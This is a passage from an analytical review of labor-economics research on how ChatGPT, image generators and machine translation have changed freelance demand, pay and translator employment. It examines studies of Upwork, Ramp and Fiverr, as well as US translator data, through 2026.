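Posts for novices grew more slowly in the typical complementary or substitutable cluster than in unaffected clusters, but they did not shrink. Clients on this platform can ask for a novice, an intermediate freelancer or a veteran, and those who choose a novice are willing to hire somebody inexperienced at a low price. Teutloff and colleagues report that demand for novices declined in complementary clusters, such as web development, but this 15% decline is relative to unaffected clusters, where novice posts had jumped by 34%. The typical complementary cluster still had about 14% more novice posts than before, and the typical substitutable cluster had about 10% more. The researchers could not see who applied, so they could not tell how many people were competing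 for those posts.

They suggest that AI made junior employees more productive, so companies had less need to hire inexperienced freelancers. That would reconcile the result with experiments in which AI tools helped novices most, but the researchers did not observe what happened inside the client companies.

### Top-rated freelancers

Writers with good reputations lost more work than other writers. Upwork gives some freelancers a "Top Rated" badge, and about a third of Hui and colleagues' sample had one. Among writers, badge holders lost 2.4% of jobs and 8.7% of earnings on top of what the others lost. Freelancers with higher hourly rates or better success rates also lost more. Qiao and colleagues found the same pattern among experienced translators.

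Hui and colleagues read this as suggestive evidence that AI hit the best freelancers hardest. But the result could also come from including months in which freelancers had no work. Suppose a top-rated writer gets work in 50 months out of 100 and an obscure one in 5, and that both then lose a tenth of those months. The first drops to 45 and the second to 4.5. Averaged over all 100 months, the top-rated writer's loss is ten times as large, although both have lost the same share of their work. A method that averages over all months will therefore make people who rarely get jobs look safe, because they have little work to lose.

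The pattern is also weaker than Hui and colleagues report. Their coefficient of −0.005 means that a writer with ten times the past earnings saw jobs fall by about one percentage point more. They describe it as an additional 0.5% reduction in jobs for every 1% increase in past earnings.

Job posts give a cleaner comparison because they don't depend on who was already getting work. In Teutloff and colleagues' substitutable clusters, posts for veteran freelancers fell by 26% relative to unaffected clusters, posts for intermediate freelancers by 24% and posts for novices by 17%, but the differences between the three levels could be due to chance. So experience probably made little difference to how much substitutable work a freelancer lost. Among designers and artists, the badge made no significant difference either, though those who had earned more in the past lost more.

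### Competition and the move into programming

As posts for substitutable work declined, applicants per post rose by 22% relative to unaffected work in Teutloff and colleagues' data. If clients kept hiring one person per post, an application's chance of success fell by about 18%. The total number of applications barely changed, which supports the view that clients had withdrawn work. If freelancers had been leaving because they expected ChatGPT to ruin the market, applications would have fallen too.

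Demirci and colleagues found that the remaining jobs were more complex and offered higher pay, even though more competition should push prices down. Average pay also rises when the cheapest jobs disappear, so this doesn't mean that anybody got a raise. Teutloff and colleagues found no significant change in clients' budgets. Liu and colleagues at first found that budgets rose by 16%, while the price clients finally paid stayed flat. In their latest version, the rise in budgets is 6% and only marginally significant.

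Some writers tried to move into programming. In the earlier version of their study, Liu and colleagues looked at freelancers who had bid only on text work before ChatGPT's release. In months when they placed at least one bid, these freelancers became 14.7 percentage points more likely to bid on a programming job, compared with freelancers from unaffected submarkets. Over all months, including those of people who had stopped bidding, the increase was about one percentage point.

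Freelancers who shifted toward programming seem to have done better than those who did not. In the latest version, they had no measurable loss of earnings and earned more per bid, while the others lost both bids and income. But the researchers grouped people by what they did after the release, and freelancers with higher ratings and better past earnings were more likely to shift, so those who shifted might have done just as well if they had not.

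Programming work also became scarcer and more competitive. Job posts fell by 17% in submarkets dominated by scripting languages, which are relatively easy to learn, and by 21% in those dominated by compiled languages. Bids per job rose by 24% and 20%, respectively. Newcomers to programming probably went mostly to scripting work, since the total number of bids there did not fall significantly, while bids for compiled-language work dropped by 12%. Demirci and colleagues also found that clients posted less programming work. Qiao and colleagues found that web developers gained jobs, but in light of these results, that finding seems to be specific to established freelancers.

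### The dispute over image work

The studies disagree more about images. Demirci and colleagues found a 17% fall in posts for image creation, and Hui and colleagues found losses among designers and artists. Liu and colleagues found no significant effect on image work in an early version of their paper, and again in the latest version, which forms submarkets differently.

Liu and colleagues' estimate for image posts is almost exactly zero for July to November 2022, with a 95% confidence interval from about −8% to +8%. For the months after ChatGPT's release, the estimate is −5%, with an interval from −11% to +1%. Neither estimate is statistically significant, but both intervals are narrow enough to exclude a 17% fall, though not a small one. For payments, the July to November interval runs from −34% to +13%, which is too wide to show whether payments fell sharply, rose or stayed the same.

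Hui and colleagues' figures are within these limits. They found that designers and artists' chance of getting any job in a month fell by 1.4 percentage points. Freelancers in their whole image sample got work in 24% of months, so this is a drop of about 6% relative to the average. Those who did get work took 1.8% fewer jobs, a marginal result. Together, the two declines suggest a loss of 7% or 8% of jobs. That would make image work less affected than writing in the first year, even though the two published headline figures are nearly the same.

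Some of the remaining gap comes from timing. Liu and colleagues' first test ends in November 2022, only two months after OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 to everyone, while Demirci and colleagues had data for another eight months. Hui and colleagues start counting in April 2022, months before general access, which pulls their average effect toward zero.

The definition of image work probably matters more. In the early version of their paper, Liu and colleagues counted a submarket as image-related if its jobs called for even one image skill. A request to build an online shop and touch up its photographs would qualify, even though an image generator could not have built the shop. Such a broad category could easily hide a sharp fall in requests for simple pictures. They also suggest that the generators of the time were too limited to affect most image-related jobs.

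Teutloff and colleagues put graphic design mostly in the unaffected clusters because ChatGPT could not draw at its release. If demand for designers had collapsed after November 2022, removing them from the comparison group should have made the loss to writers look bigger. The researchers tried this, and the results hardly changed. The check would miss a collapse that was complete by November 2022, but together with Liu and colleagues' intervals it makes a large early fall across all design work unlikely. Demirci and colleagues' 17% is more plausible as a figure for image creation alone.

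### How soon the losses appeared

Clients reacted to ChatGPT almost at once. Liu and colleagues extended each affected submarket's earlier trend past the release date and compared it with the actual numbers. Measured from December 2022, posts dropped by about 10% immediately and then by roughly 5% more each month. Freelancers responded more slowly. The number of bids did not drop immediately, but then declined by 3% to 4% a month.

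This method has no comparison group, and December is an unusual month for hiring. But when Liu and colleagues ran their main comparison with a false release date of 30 November 2021, affected submarkets did not fall behind the others, so a seasonal dip is unlikely to explain the whole drop. Their month-by-month comparison with unaffected submarkets also shows the gap widening after the release. On Upwork, Hui and colleagues found that jobs and earnings fell soon after ChatGPT appeared and kept falling until their data ended in April 2023.

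The studies' results also differ because the loss grew over time. Hui and colleagues had five months of data after the release, and the others had eight or nine. The early period, when many clients had not yet tried the tool, makes up more of a five-month average, so that average would be lower even if all the studies had measured the same market in the same way.

None of the averages is a good estimate of demand at the end of the first year, because each includes the milder first months. The direction of demand after that is less certain. Liu and colleagues raise the possibility of a U-shaped path, in which demand partly recovers as clients learn which work they still want people to do and freelancers finish changing their skills. Nine months of data is not enough to distinguish the first half of this path from a lasting decline.

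## Freelance demand and prices from 2024 to 2026

Demand for the freelance work most exposed to AI kept weakening after the first year. On Upwork, translators and writers fell further behind other freelancers in 2025 than they had in 2023 and 2024, and in 2026 client spending on the whole platform shrank by about a tenth. It is harder to establish whether prices fell, because most freelancers leave their advertised rates unchanged and the clearest accounts of price cuts come from interviews.

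### Contracts on Upwork up to early 2026

Siddiq and Zhang collected all 201,857 searchable Upwork profiles in March 2026 and kept the 49,610 freelancers who had started a contract in 2022 and listed a line of work. They counted each person's new contracts per quarter from the start of 2021, for a total of 2.26 million. They then gave each line of work an exposure score and compared the changes in new contracts after ChatGPT's release.

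Translation had the highest score. Relative to work with a score of zero, demand for translators fell by 7.0% over the whole period after the release and by 9.6% over the last four quarters, from April 2025 to March 2026. These figures imply a fall of about 5.9% for the first ten quarters, so the gap grew.

Both numbers are small compared with the 21% fall in writing and coding posts that Demirci and colleagues found within eight months, but periods without work shrink the estimates, as they did in Hui and colleagues' study. Siddiq and Zhang use the logarithm of one plus the number of contracts, and 52% of their observations had no contracts. If 48 of every 100 translators went from four contracts to three and the other 52 had none throughout, the total number of contracts would fall by 25%, but this method would show a fall of 10%. The real loss of contracts in 2025 could therefore be about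 twice the published 9.6%.

The comparison group is also a strange one for a study of creative work. The scores cover only what a language model could speed up without other software, and a language model alone cannot draw:

| Work on Upwork | Exposure score |
|---|---|
| Translation | 0.80 |
| Creative writing | 0.67 |
| Copywriting, articles and blogs | 0.62 |
| Editing and proofreading | 0.53 |
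| Web development | 0.31 |
| Mobile and desktop software | 0.05 |
| Illustration | 0.05 |
| Graphic design and logos | 0.00 |

Designers, illustrators and programmers thus help set the baseline for translators and writers. If image generators and coding tools also reduced work for those groups, the translators' actual loss is larger than the estimate. The study also can't show how designers and illustrators fared, because they are part of the baseline.

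The sample excludes freelancers who closed their accounts before March 2026. They may have lost the most, so the study may understate losses. It also excludes freelancers who joined after 2022, which can overstate losses. If a client replaced an established translator with a newcomer, the study counts a lost contract even though a person still did the work. The estimates therefore describe how established freelancers fared, which may differ from total demand for human translation.

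### Company spending at Ramp

*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) examines spending by firms that hire freelancers. It uses payments made from mid-2021 to September 2025 by customers of Ramp, the corporate card and bill-payment software company where Stevens works, and covers firms that paid a freelance platform in both of the first two quarters of 2022. The share of these firms' spending that went to freelance platforms fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that had paid a platform in the second quarter of 2022 paid none three years later.

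To estimate how much AI spending replaced each dollar of freelance spending, Stevens divided the firms into four groups by how much they had relied on freelance platforms. By the third quarter of 2025, the platform share of spending had fallen by 15 percentage points more in the most reliant group than in the least reliant, and the AI share had risen by 0.8 points more. Stevens estimates that the most reliant group spent an additional $0.03 on AI for every $1 it cut from platforms. (Dividing 0.8 by 15 gives $0.05, which fits better with the 20- to 25-fold saving the paper reports.) In the second most reliant group, the figure was $0.30, and the effects were significant only in the final quarter.

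A low ratio could mean that AI is very cheap, or that much of the fall in platform spending had nothing to do with AI. If ordinary turnover caused half of the 15-point drop, the same AI spending replaced only half as much freelance work, and the ratio doubles.

Ordinary turnover was probably substantial, because Stevens selected firms that were buying in early 2022. A start-up that hired a freelancer to build its first website may not need another one. If one in five buyers stopped each year for reasons unrelated to AI, 49% would have stopped after three years. Among the heaviest users, the share of spending that went through platforms was even more likely to fall. Stevens describes these as firms that put at least 75% of their spending through platforms in a single quarter, and such a firm is likely to be very small or very new. Once it rents an office and pays for software, its platform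 share drops even if it keeps hiring the same freelancers. There is a hint of this in the records, where the heaviest users' platform share was significantly higher in late 2021 than in the first half of 2022, so it had started to fall before ChatGPT existed.

The AI side of the ratio is also doubtful. Across all the firms, the AI share rose more than five times as much as the platform share fell, so most AI spending must have served other purposes. But Stevens counts only payments to OpenAI and Anthropic, which leaves out Google, Microsoft and the hours employees spend prompting and checking. The platforms in the study also sell far more than creative work. Besides Upwork and Fiverr, they include Toptal, known for software developers, and Catalant, known for business consultants. A firm could also have kept its freelancers but started paying them directly.

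Ramp's marketing piece *AI's first substitution* says that companies are "keeping or re-investing the savings", but the study measured neither. Ramp advertises its spending data on the same page, so it has an interest in a striking result.

The share of these firms' spending that went to platforms had been falling since 2021, but some of the early decline probably came from growth in their other spending. By the third quarter of 2024, their total spending on platforms had also started to shrink, and it kept shrinking. This was a real loss of business for the platforms, whatever caused it.

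### Results at Upwork and Fiverr

Upwork's accounts show a similar slump from 2024, then a brief recovery and a steeper fall. Client spending on the platform rose 2% to $1.02 billion in the third quarter of 2025, after five difficult quarters, according to Quartr's *Upwork (UPWK) Q3 2025 earnings summary* (2026). Upwork (2026) told investors that spending was $914 million a year later, a fall of 10%.

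| | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client spending in the quarter | $1.02 billion | $966 million | $914 million |
| Active clients | 794,000 | 763,000 | about 717,000 (calculated) |
| Annual spending per active client | $5,036 | $5,230 | $5,418 |

The client count for 2025 comes from Upwork (2025), and the figures for the second quarter of 2026 come from PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand*. The last client count is calculated from the other numbers. In the year to June 2026, 763,000 clients spent an average of $5,230 each, for a total of $3.99 billion. Replacing spending from the third quarter of 2025 with spending from the third quarter of 2026 brings the total to $3.88 billion. At an average of $5,418 per client, that means roughly 717,000 clients, almost 10% fewer than a year earlier.

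Upwork presents the record spending per client as a sign that clients are moving to more valuable work. But spending per client would also rise if small clients left. The year's total fell by about $115 million while the number of clients fell by about 77,000. If the departing clients had each spent about $1,500 a year, their exit would explain the whole change, even if the remaining clients spent no more than before. Some clients did spend more, since Upwork reports 7% more contracts worth at least $100,000. But average spending per contract rose by 9% while total spending fell by 10%, which suggests that the number of contracts dropped by about 18% in a year.

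Upwork attributes part of this to AI. It had earlier classed about 10% of client spending as more exposed to automation, and PYMNTS reports that in the second quarter of 2026 this work was disappearing faster than the company had expected. Upwork lowered its revenue forecast for the year from $775 million to $740 million, according to StockStory's *UPWK Q2 Deep Dive* (2026). The exposed work would have been worth about $102 million in the third quarter of 2025, and client spending was $106 million lower a year later, so even losing all of that work would not explain the whole drop.

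One likely reason is that fewer people found the site. Upwork says AI assistants are replacing the web searches that used to bring customers to it. That is an effect of AI, but it may not be displacement, because a client who never reaches Upwork might hire a freelancer elsewhere. Fiverr's management also expects search changes to hold back traffic into 2027 (Edgeman, 2026, *Fiverr International Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*). Fiverr's revenue was $90.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, down 7% from $97.8 million in the second (Edgeman, 2026, *Fiverr International (NYSE:FVRR) Releases Quarterly Earnings Results, Misses Expectations By $0.02 EPS*). Third-quarter revenue was still higher than the company had forecast in July, when it cut its guidance and turned to more complex projects (Globes, 2026, *Fiverr cuts guidance as AI bites*).

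AI also creates freelance work. Upwork's clients spent $112 million on freelancers with AI skills in the third quarter of 2026, $40 million (55%) more than a year earlier. Spending on other freelancers fell 15%, from about $948 million to $802 million, so the increase offset just over a quarter of the decline. Some of the $40 million may not be new work, because a copywriter who adds an AI skill to a profile could move existing work into the category.

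In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhu, Tyson and Hui (2025) studied jobs involving generative AI on another large freelancing market, with 1.8 million job posts and 3.8 million users. ChatGPT was the leading tool in these jobs, and the researchers examined which skills clients wanted alongside it and what they asked freelancers to do. These posts show where new demand appears but not the net effect, because a client who asks for "blog posts using ChatGPT" might have posted an ordinary writing job in 2021.

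### What clients weigh in hiring

Total spending can fall because clients buy less work or because they pay less for it. Siddiq and Zhang's main interest was whether clients now choose freelancers differently. They grouped the information in each profile into four blocks:

- self-presentation: the title, description, skill tags and country
- credentials: education, past jobs and portfolio
- reputation: earlier contracts, feedback, ratings and badges
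- price: the posted hourly rate

They used a small language model to convert the text into lists of numbers, so that profiles with similar meanings have similar numbers. For every quarter, they fitted a regression to predict each freelancer's number of contracts and calculated how much each block adds to the prediction.

The amount a block adds depends on which other blocks the regression already includes, since good credentials and good reviews often go together. Siddiq and Zhang therefore used Shapley values, which average a block's contribution over every order in which the blocks could enter. With $K$ the set of all blocks and $\hat{y}(S)$ the prediction from a subset $S$, the value of block $k$ is

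$$\phi_k = \sum_{S \subseteq K \setminus \{k\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|K|-|S|-1)!}{|K|!}\,\bigl[\hat{y}(S \cup \{k\}) - \hat{y}(S)\bigr]$$

In an invented example with two blocks, reputation alone raises a freelancer's prediction by 0.30 above the average, price alone by 0.10, and both together by 0.36. Reputation adds 0.30 if it enters first and 0.26 if it enters second, so its value is the mean of the two, 0.28. Price adds 0.10 if it enters first and 0.06 if it enters second, so its value is 0.08. The two values sum to 0.36, the full increase above the average.

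After ChatGPT's release, the values of self-presentation, credentials and reputation fell by 2.8%, 2.4% and 2.9% in the most exposed work relative to unexposed work, while the value of price rose by 1.1%. In the last four quarters, the combined value of the first three was down 10.1% and the value of price was up 1.8%. Siddiq and Zhang interpret this as a shift from skill and reputation toward price.

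That interpretation is weaker than it looks. A Shapley value here measures how far a block raises or lowers someone's predicted contracts, and the four values sum to the prediction, so when translators get fewer contracts, at least one of them must fall. The profile text also reveals a person's occupation. If clients order less translation, profiles containing the word "translator" will predict fewer contracts, and the value of self-presentation will drop even if clients who still hire translators care about experience as much as ever.

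Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge that the total decline is mechanical and put more weight on the rise in the value of price, which happened despite that decline. But their main regression fits one set of price coefficients for the whole platform in each quarter. If translators and writers charge less than other freelancers, and clients in every line of work were turning to cheaper freelancers, the value of price would rise most in exposed work even if nothing specific to that work had changed. A more flexible prediction method gave similar results, but they leave the same ambiguity.

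### The theory of commoditization

A more direct test needs a reason why skill might matter less. Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson (2026), in *The Commoditization of Labor*, supply one, although their examples are fast-food kitchens, warehouses and call centers. In their model, a job consists of many tasks. A share $s$ of the tasks is standardized, so their output depends only on the quality of the firm's technology, $z$. The output of the others depends on how well the worker suits the job, $\omega$. Total output is

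$$A = z^{s}\,\omega^{1-s}$$

If half of the tasks are standardized, a worker with twice the aptitude produces 41% more, because $2^{0.5} = 1.41$. If 90% are standardized, the same worker produces only 7% more. The firm then has little reason to be choosy about whom it hires, so it can fill a vacancy quickly. It therefore loses less when someone refuses its offer or quits, and it can pay less.

Wages can therefore fall while productivity rises, even though people still do every task. In automation, by contrast, machines take tasks away from workers. Kim (2026), in *Discussion of "The Commoditization of Labor"*, summarizes a calculation from the model in which very large firms raise the standardized share from 0.50 to 0.63. Their pay premium over small firms drops from 50% to 30%, while their output per worker rises by more than 25%.

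The theory only partly fits freelance platforms. Fukui and colleagues assume that firms pay to create lasting jobs and must refill them, whereas a client who wants one logo has no lasting job to fill. In the model, standardization also helps workers find jobs because firms turn fewer of them away, and it lowers labor's overall share of income only if firms differ in quality. The idea that applies to Upwork is that a client has less reason to pay for a strong writer when an AI tool brings a weak writer's draft close to the strong writer's.

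Siddiq and Zhang derived two predictions from this. In exposed work, freelancers with strong profiles should lose some of their lead over those with weak profiles, and demand should move from expensive freelancers to cheap ones. They split the sample in half by each measure and compared how the gap in demand changed:

| Change in the gap, most exposed work relative to unexposed | Whole period | Last four quarters |
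|---|---|---|
| Strong profiles over weak profiles | −6.2% | −10.3% |
| High price over low price | −3.2% (not significant) | −7.9% |

Both gaps moved in the predicted direction, and more so toward the end. But the logarithm alone can produce the first result, just as it may have made top-rated writers seem to lose most in the first year. If every translator lost a tenth of their contracts, the measured gap between one who used to get ten a quarter and one who used to get one every two quarters would narrow by 0.06, about the size of the published estimate. The problem is serious here because Siddiq and Zhang's measure of a strong profile correlates at 0.71 with how much work a person already had. The logarithm should distort the price comparison less, but expensive freelancers also had more contracts than cheap ones before ChatGPT.

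A placebo test gives another reason for caution. Siddiq and Zhang shuffled the exposure scores among the 102 lines of work 2,000 times and repeated the analysis. For the whole period, 35% of the shuffles produced a change in the profile gap at least as large as the real one, and 41% did so for the price gap. For the last four quarters, the shares were 17% and 12%. Only 0.5% of the shuffles matched or exceeded both of the later results at once, but two results occur together less often than either does alone, even when neither is unusual. The evidence for commoditization on Upwork is therefore suggestive, and it comes mostly from 2025 and early 2026.

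Siddiq and Zhang also saw each profile and posted rate only as of March 2026. This may matter little for price. Where they could check, posted rates correlated at 0.85 with the hourly rates the same people had earned before ChatGPT, and a freelancer's rate typically varied by about $8 over time, while rates differed by about $46 between freelancers. But anyone who cut their rate after losing work would be counted as cheap for the whole period, which would make cheap freelancers look worse off and hide some of any shift toward them.

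Clients can pay less by hiring cheaper freelancers, even if each freelancer's rate stays the same. However, the evidence that rates were stable covers only hourly contracts. 61% of contracts had a fixed price, and Siddiq and Zhang could not observe how the price of a given task changed.

### How faster work becomes a lower price

Freelancers in Bangladesh describe fixed prices for small tasks. In *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 of them between May and August 2025, mostly students who sold design, web development, marketing or writing on platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr. Twenty-one used generative AI in their work, and sixteen, including thirteen of those users, said that it was replacing freelance work.

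One participant had belonged to a group of freelancers with an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than $5. The rule broke down, and logos now sold for $1 to $3. Another participant estimated that AI took at most 15 minutes to make a logo that used to take three to five days. At $2 per logo instead of $5, a designer needs two and a half times as many orders to earn the same amount.

The first freelancer blamed inexperienced newcomers who underbid, then template services such as Canva, and also AI. Cheap templates were available before image generators, and a crowded market can push prices below their previous minimum without new technology. AI could still have made the crowding worse by letting beginners produce passable logos.

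Bargaining can also lower prices. A participant who does search optimization and social media marketing said that clients had offered less for a project, explaining, "I can do this with AI, too." Such a client doesn't have to use AI. As long as the threat is believable, the freelancer has to charge less than the client's time and trouble are worth. In Fukui and colleagues' model, a firm similarly pays less because it could easily find somebody else, but here the alternative is to hire nobody. An exposure score wouldn't capture this kind of loss if the client overestimated what AI can do.

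Clients also divide the work in new ways. A web developer told Hasan that clients often build 60% to 70% of a software project with AI, then get stuck and need a fairly senior developer to finish it. A designer described clients who send an AI-generated idea as the brief, which she then has to redo. *From Producing to Validating*, based on separate interviews with freelancers, reports that clients pay less for correcting an AI draft than they used to pay for original work. It also cites research in which people cut the pay of workers who used AI even when the output was equally good. The discount may therefore reflect how much effort clients think a job takes, although finding errors in fluent text or working code can take longer than they expect.

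Hasan describes an "adoption bind" in which each freelancer has to use AI to keep up, but when everyone does, the work looks easier and its price falls. Eleven of the sixteen freelancers who saw AI replacing work thought it threatened beginners, basic tasks or other trades, but not their own work.

The interviews can't show how common any of this is. Hasan recruited the 30 participants through personal contacts and Facebook groups, only three of them described pressure on prices directly, and none said that their own use of AI had lowered what they charged. Hasan proposes that platforms measure the price clients offer for the same kind of task over time, which would separate a real price cut from a change in the mix of jobs. Hasan also proposes measuring the share of jobs that new accounts win, which would show whether beginners can still get started.

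## Translation: from Google Translate to language models

Translators faced cheap machine competition long before other creative workers. Babel Fish, one of the first widely available online translation services, opened in 1997, according to an essay by the Oxford economist Frey. Google Translate followed in 2006. Online translation was already 25 years old when ChatGPT was released. Qiao and colleagues found that established freelance translators accepted 9.0% fewer jobs after that release. Researchers can use this long record to estimate the time between a tool becoming usable and people losing work.

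Whether a machine translation is usable depends on the buyer. A tourist can manage with a clumsy translation of a menu. An agency can use a machine's draft if correcting it takes less time than translating from scratch. A manufacturer can print an unchecked safety leaflet only if the machine makes no serious errors. Machine translation reached these standards at different times, so there is more than one lag to measure.

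### Post-editing and its pay

Agencies usually pay freelancers by the word, both for translating from scratch and for post-editing a draft that the agency has produced by machine. The freelancer's income is

$$\text{income per hour} = \text{words per hour} \times \text{rate per word}$$

so a lower rate does no harm if speed rises enough. Suppose a translator writes 400 words an hour at $0.12 a word, and an agency then offers half that rate for post-editing:

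| Work | Words per hour | Rate per word | Income per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating from scratch | 400 | $0.12 | $48 |
| Post-editing, twice as fast | 800 | $0.06 | $48 |
| Post-editing, 50% faster | 600 | $0.06 | $36 |
| Post-editing, no faster | 400 | $0.06 | $24 |

In the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* (2026), a translator of legal, financial and academic texts says that agencies in her field cut their per-word rates by about 50% when they brought in post-editing. Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles into Czech, says that one big agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video. A 45-minute episode would then pay $67.50 instead of $225. A translator who used to spend nine hours on the episode would have to finish it in 2.7 hours to earn the same hourly income.

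People in the industry disagree about how much time post-editing saves. *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI* (2023), published in the newsletter Understanding AI, quotes Arle Lommel, an analyst at the research firm CSA, who argues that post-editing lets translators translate more words per hour. But many translators told the newsletter that machine drafts were often so bad that fixing them took more work than starting over. Both can be right, because the benefit varies with the language and the translation system. *DivEMT* (2022) provides a dataset for studying this variation, which compares professionals' productivity across very different languages.

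Speed also depends on how carefully the translator checks. Mark Rawson, who translates between English and Chinese, told the Financial Times that a thorough check means reading the source and the draft at the same time, which he finds "two or three times harder" than translating. A translator who skims the draft can maintain their hourly income but will miss more errors.

Even translators who keep the same hourly income need more work to fill the week. In the example, translating 10,000 words a week used to bring in $1,200 for 25 hours. At half the rate and twice the speed, they bring in $600 for 12.5 hours, so the translator has to find another 10,000 words. Lommel estimated that clients pay about 60% of the full price for a post-edited translation. For clients to double their orders in response to that 40% discount, demand would need a price elasticity of about 1.4.

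Post-editing also changes who does the work. *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) likens it to piecework, because translators fix fragments of a draft that the agency considers mostly finished instead of handling a whole text. Many experienced translators told the Financial Times that they refuse such jobs and that less skilled people are taking them. Translators who choose to leave the occupation for this reason are still displaced, because they leave in response to clients paying less for human work. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) mentions anecdotal reports of such departures and of a shortage of good subtitlers.

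Post-editing may be a temporary stage. The Financial Times reports that more companies are starting to skip it because they are satisfied with the raw machine translation. When a company skips it, there is no work for a translator, even at a lower rate of pay.

### Google Translate in 695 local labor markets

The effect of earlier, rougher machine translation is harder to see, because the number of American translators was still growing. Llanos-Paredes and Frey therefore compared 695 local labor markets in the United States after 2010, when Google released its translation app. They used local interest in Google Translate as a measure of its use, and found weaker employment of translators and interpreters where use was higher. Frey estimates that this added up to about 28,000 fewer new jobs nationwide between 2010 and 2023.

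The 28,000 missing jobs are a large number for a small occupation. Understanding AI, citing the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, gives 58,400 translators and interpreters in 2010 and 69,400 in 2021, a rise of 19%. If the missing jobs had all existed by 2021, the rise would have been 67%, or almost 5% a year. That is not impossible, since the number had been climbing steeply before 2010, but that boom would have had to continue for another decade.

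The main difficulty is that areas that use Google Translate heavily differ from others in many ways. For example, a city with a growing immigrant population may search for Google Translate more and also need more hospital interpreters, which would hide some of the harm to translators' employment. Llanos-Paredes and Frey addressed this with an instrumental variable, a factor that affects how much an area uses Google Translate but has no other influence on translators' jobs. Hypothetically, a phone company's promotion might put the app on more phones in one city than in another. If translator employment then grew more slowly in the first city, Google Translate would be the likely reason. The economists report that the main result was supported by both their instrument and a set of placebo regressions, which look for an effect in places or periods where there should be none.

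Google Translate's effect on the national number of translators is less certain than its local effect. Translator employment in areas that used the tool heavily fell behind employment in areas that used it lightly, but this comparison cannot show how many translators the country would have if nobody used it. The comparison also probably underestimates the effect, because translators sell to distant clients. If a company in Chicago replaces a translator in rural Ohio with Google Translate, the use is counted in Chicago and the lost work in Ohio.

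Bureau Works, a translation software vendor, objects that ordinary people search for Google Translate, whereas large companies buy most translation through long-term contracts. It adds that agencies use their own networks of freelancers and rarely advertise for them. The first point is a fair criticism of using local search interest to measure business use. The second matters less, because Llanos-Paredes and Frey had data on translator employment as well as job adverts.

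They used the adverts mainly to study demand for language skills in other occupations. In areas that used machine translation heavily, employers posted fewer jobs that required Spanish, Chinese, German, French or Japanese. The decline was milder in IT and engineering. Counts of translators exclude jobs like that of a sales representative whose employer no longer needs a German speaker, so translator employment understates how much paid language work has disappeared.

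The number of American translators kept growing after Google Translate appeared, but the growth soon slowed. The Financial Times dates the slowdown to around 2010, about when the app was released and four years after the website launched. The 2008–2009 recession could also have slowed hiring then, so the comparison between local areas is better evidence than the national trend.

### The switch to neural translation in 2016

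In *AI-Driven Labor Substitution*, Yilmaz, Naumovska and Aggarwal used the introduction of Google's neural translation system in 2016 and 2017 as a natural experiment on a large freelance platform. Google upgraded some languages before others, so they could compare language pairs that already had the new system with pairs that did not. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, the number of transactions for regular, "analytic" translation fell by 13–20%. The number for more creative work, such as adapting a slogan for another culture, did not change.

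This comparison largely avoids a problem with the later studies of ChatGPT, in which clients and freelancers could move into the comparison group's work. A client who needs a contract in French can't use one in Icelandic instead, and few translators can switch languages when demand falls. However, Google began with widely used languages, whose markets could have been changing for other reasons.

The researchers found the drop both in the market as a whole and among individual translators, so it was not just caused by different people joining the platform. Earnings fell, but prices did not change significantly. Clients appear to have stopped buying some translations while paying the usual price for the rest.

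Their evidence on ChatGPT comes from Stack Exchange, a group of forums where people answer each other's questions for free, and does not cover paid translation. The researchers found a similar pattern there, with analytical subjects more affected than cultural and emotional ones, but nobody loses paid work when a forum user asks a chatbot instead.

Staff jobs held up better than freelance work after the neural upgrade. An OECD working paper, *Not lost in translation*, tracked online vacancies for language professionals in ten countries from 2015 to 2019. *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* (2023), a press release from Lightcast, which supplied the data, reported that translation apps had not reduced the number of postings, although employers increasingly asked for AI skills. Freelancers lost some work to neural translation within about a year, while vacancies showed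 no drop after three. Lightcast published the press release five months after ChatGPT's release, but its title goes beyond the data, which ended three years before ChatGPT's release.

### Years of growth despite the predictions

People have overestimated machine translation since it began. Frey recounts that researchers made the first significant attempt on an IBM computer in 1954, and that American interest in Russian scientific papers then brought in funding during the Cold War. In 1966, the influential ALPAC report questioned whether machine translation was feasible, and funding fell. Marc Eybert-Guillon, who runs a company that translates video games, told Understanding AI in 2023 that his profession had been "in danger" for ten years and that "it still hasn't happened".

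*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) cites a Bureau of Labor Statistics projection that demand for translators would increase rapidly, partly because automated translation was still limited and partly because of demographic trends. In June 2024, Michigan Public reported that the "great AI massacre of translator jobs" had still not arrived, even at the language-learning company Duolingo.

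Cheaper translation also led clients to order more of it. Companies and governments produce billions of documents a year, and only a tiny fraction are ever translated. CSA estimates that worldwide revenue from language services grew by 23% after inflation between 2012 and 2022. Because prices per word were falling, the volume must have grown faster. If the average price fell by 20%, for example, a 23% rise in revenue would mean 54% more words. The real volume is uncertain because CSA's figure includes interpreting and other services. Frey reports slower growth in the United States, where industry revenue rose by 10%, from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021. Unless those figures already allow for inflation, revenue rose more slowly than American consumer prices.

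Pay was already getting worse during these years. The median income of American translators and interpreters fell by 8% between 2010 and 2021, from $60,357 to $55,483 in 2023 dollars. In early 2022, before ChatGPT, 77% of independent translators in Slator's *European Translation Survey 2022* were concerned about pressure on prices. The optimists were therefore right that translators would keep their jobs through the 2010s, but headcounts made translators' situation look better than pay did.

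### American jobs and pay up to 2026

The number of jobs has since fallen too. The Financial Times reports that translators and interpreters' share of US employment is now almost 20% below its peak, after a marked fall in the last five years. Their number had risen 19% between 2010 and 2021, and the decline began at about the end of that period. The earlier rise also fits the newspaper's account of the 2010s, because total US employment grew too, so translators' share of it rose by much less than 19%.

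When total employment is growing, the number of translators falls by less than their share of it. If total employment has grown by 5% since the peak, a 20% fall in the share means 16% fewer translators. Measuring from a peak also exaggerates the drop somewhat, because the highest in a series of survey estimates for a small occupation probably partly reflects sampling error.

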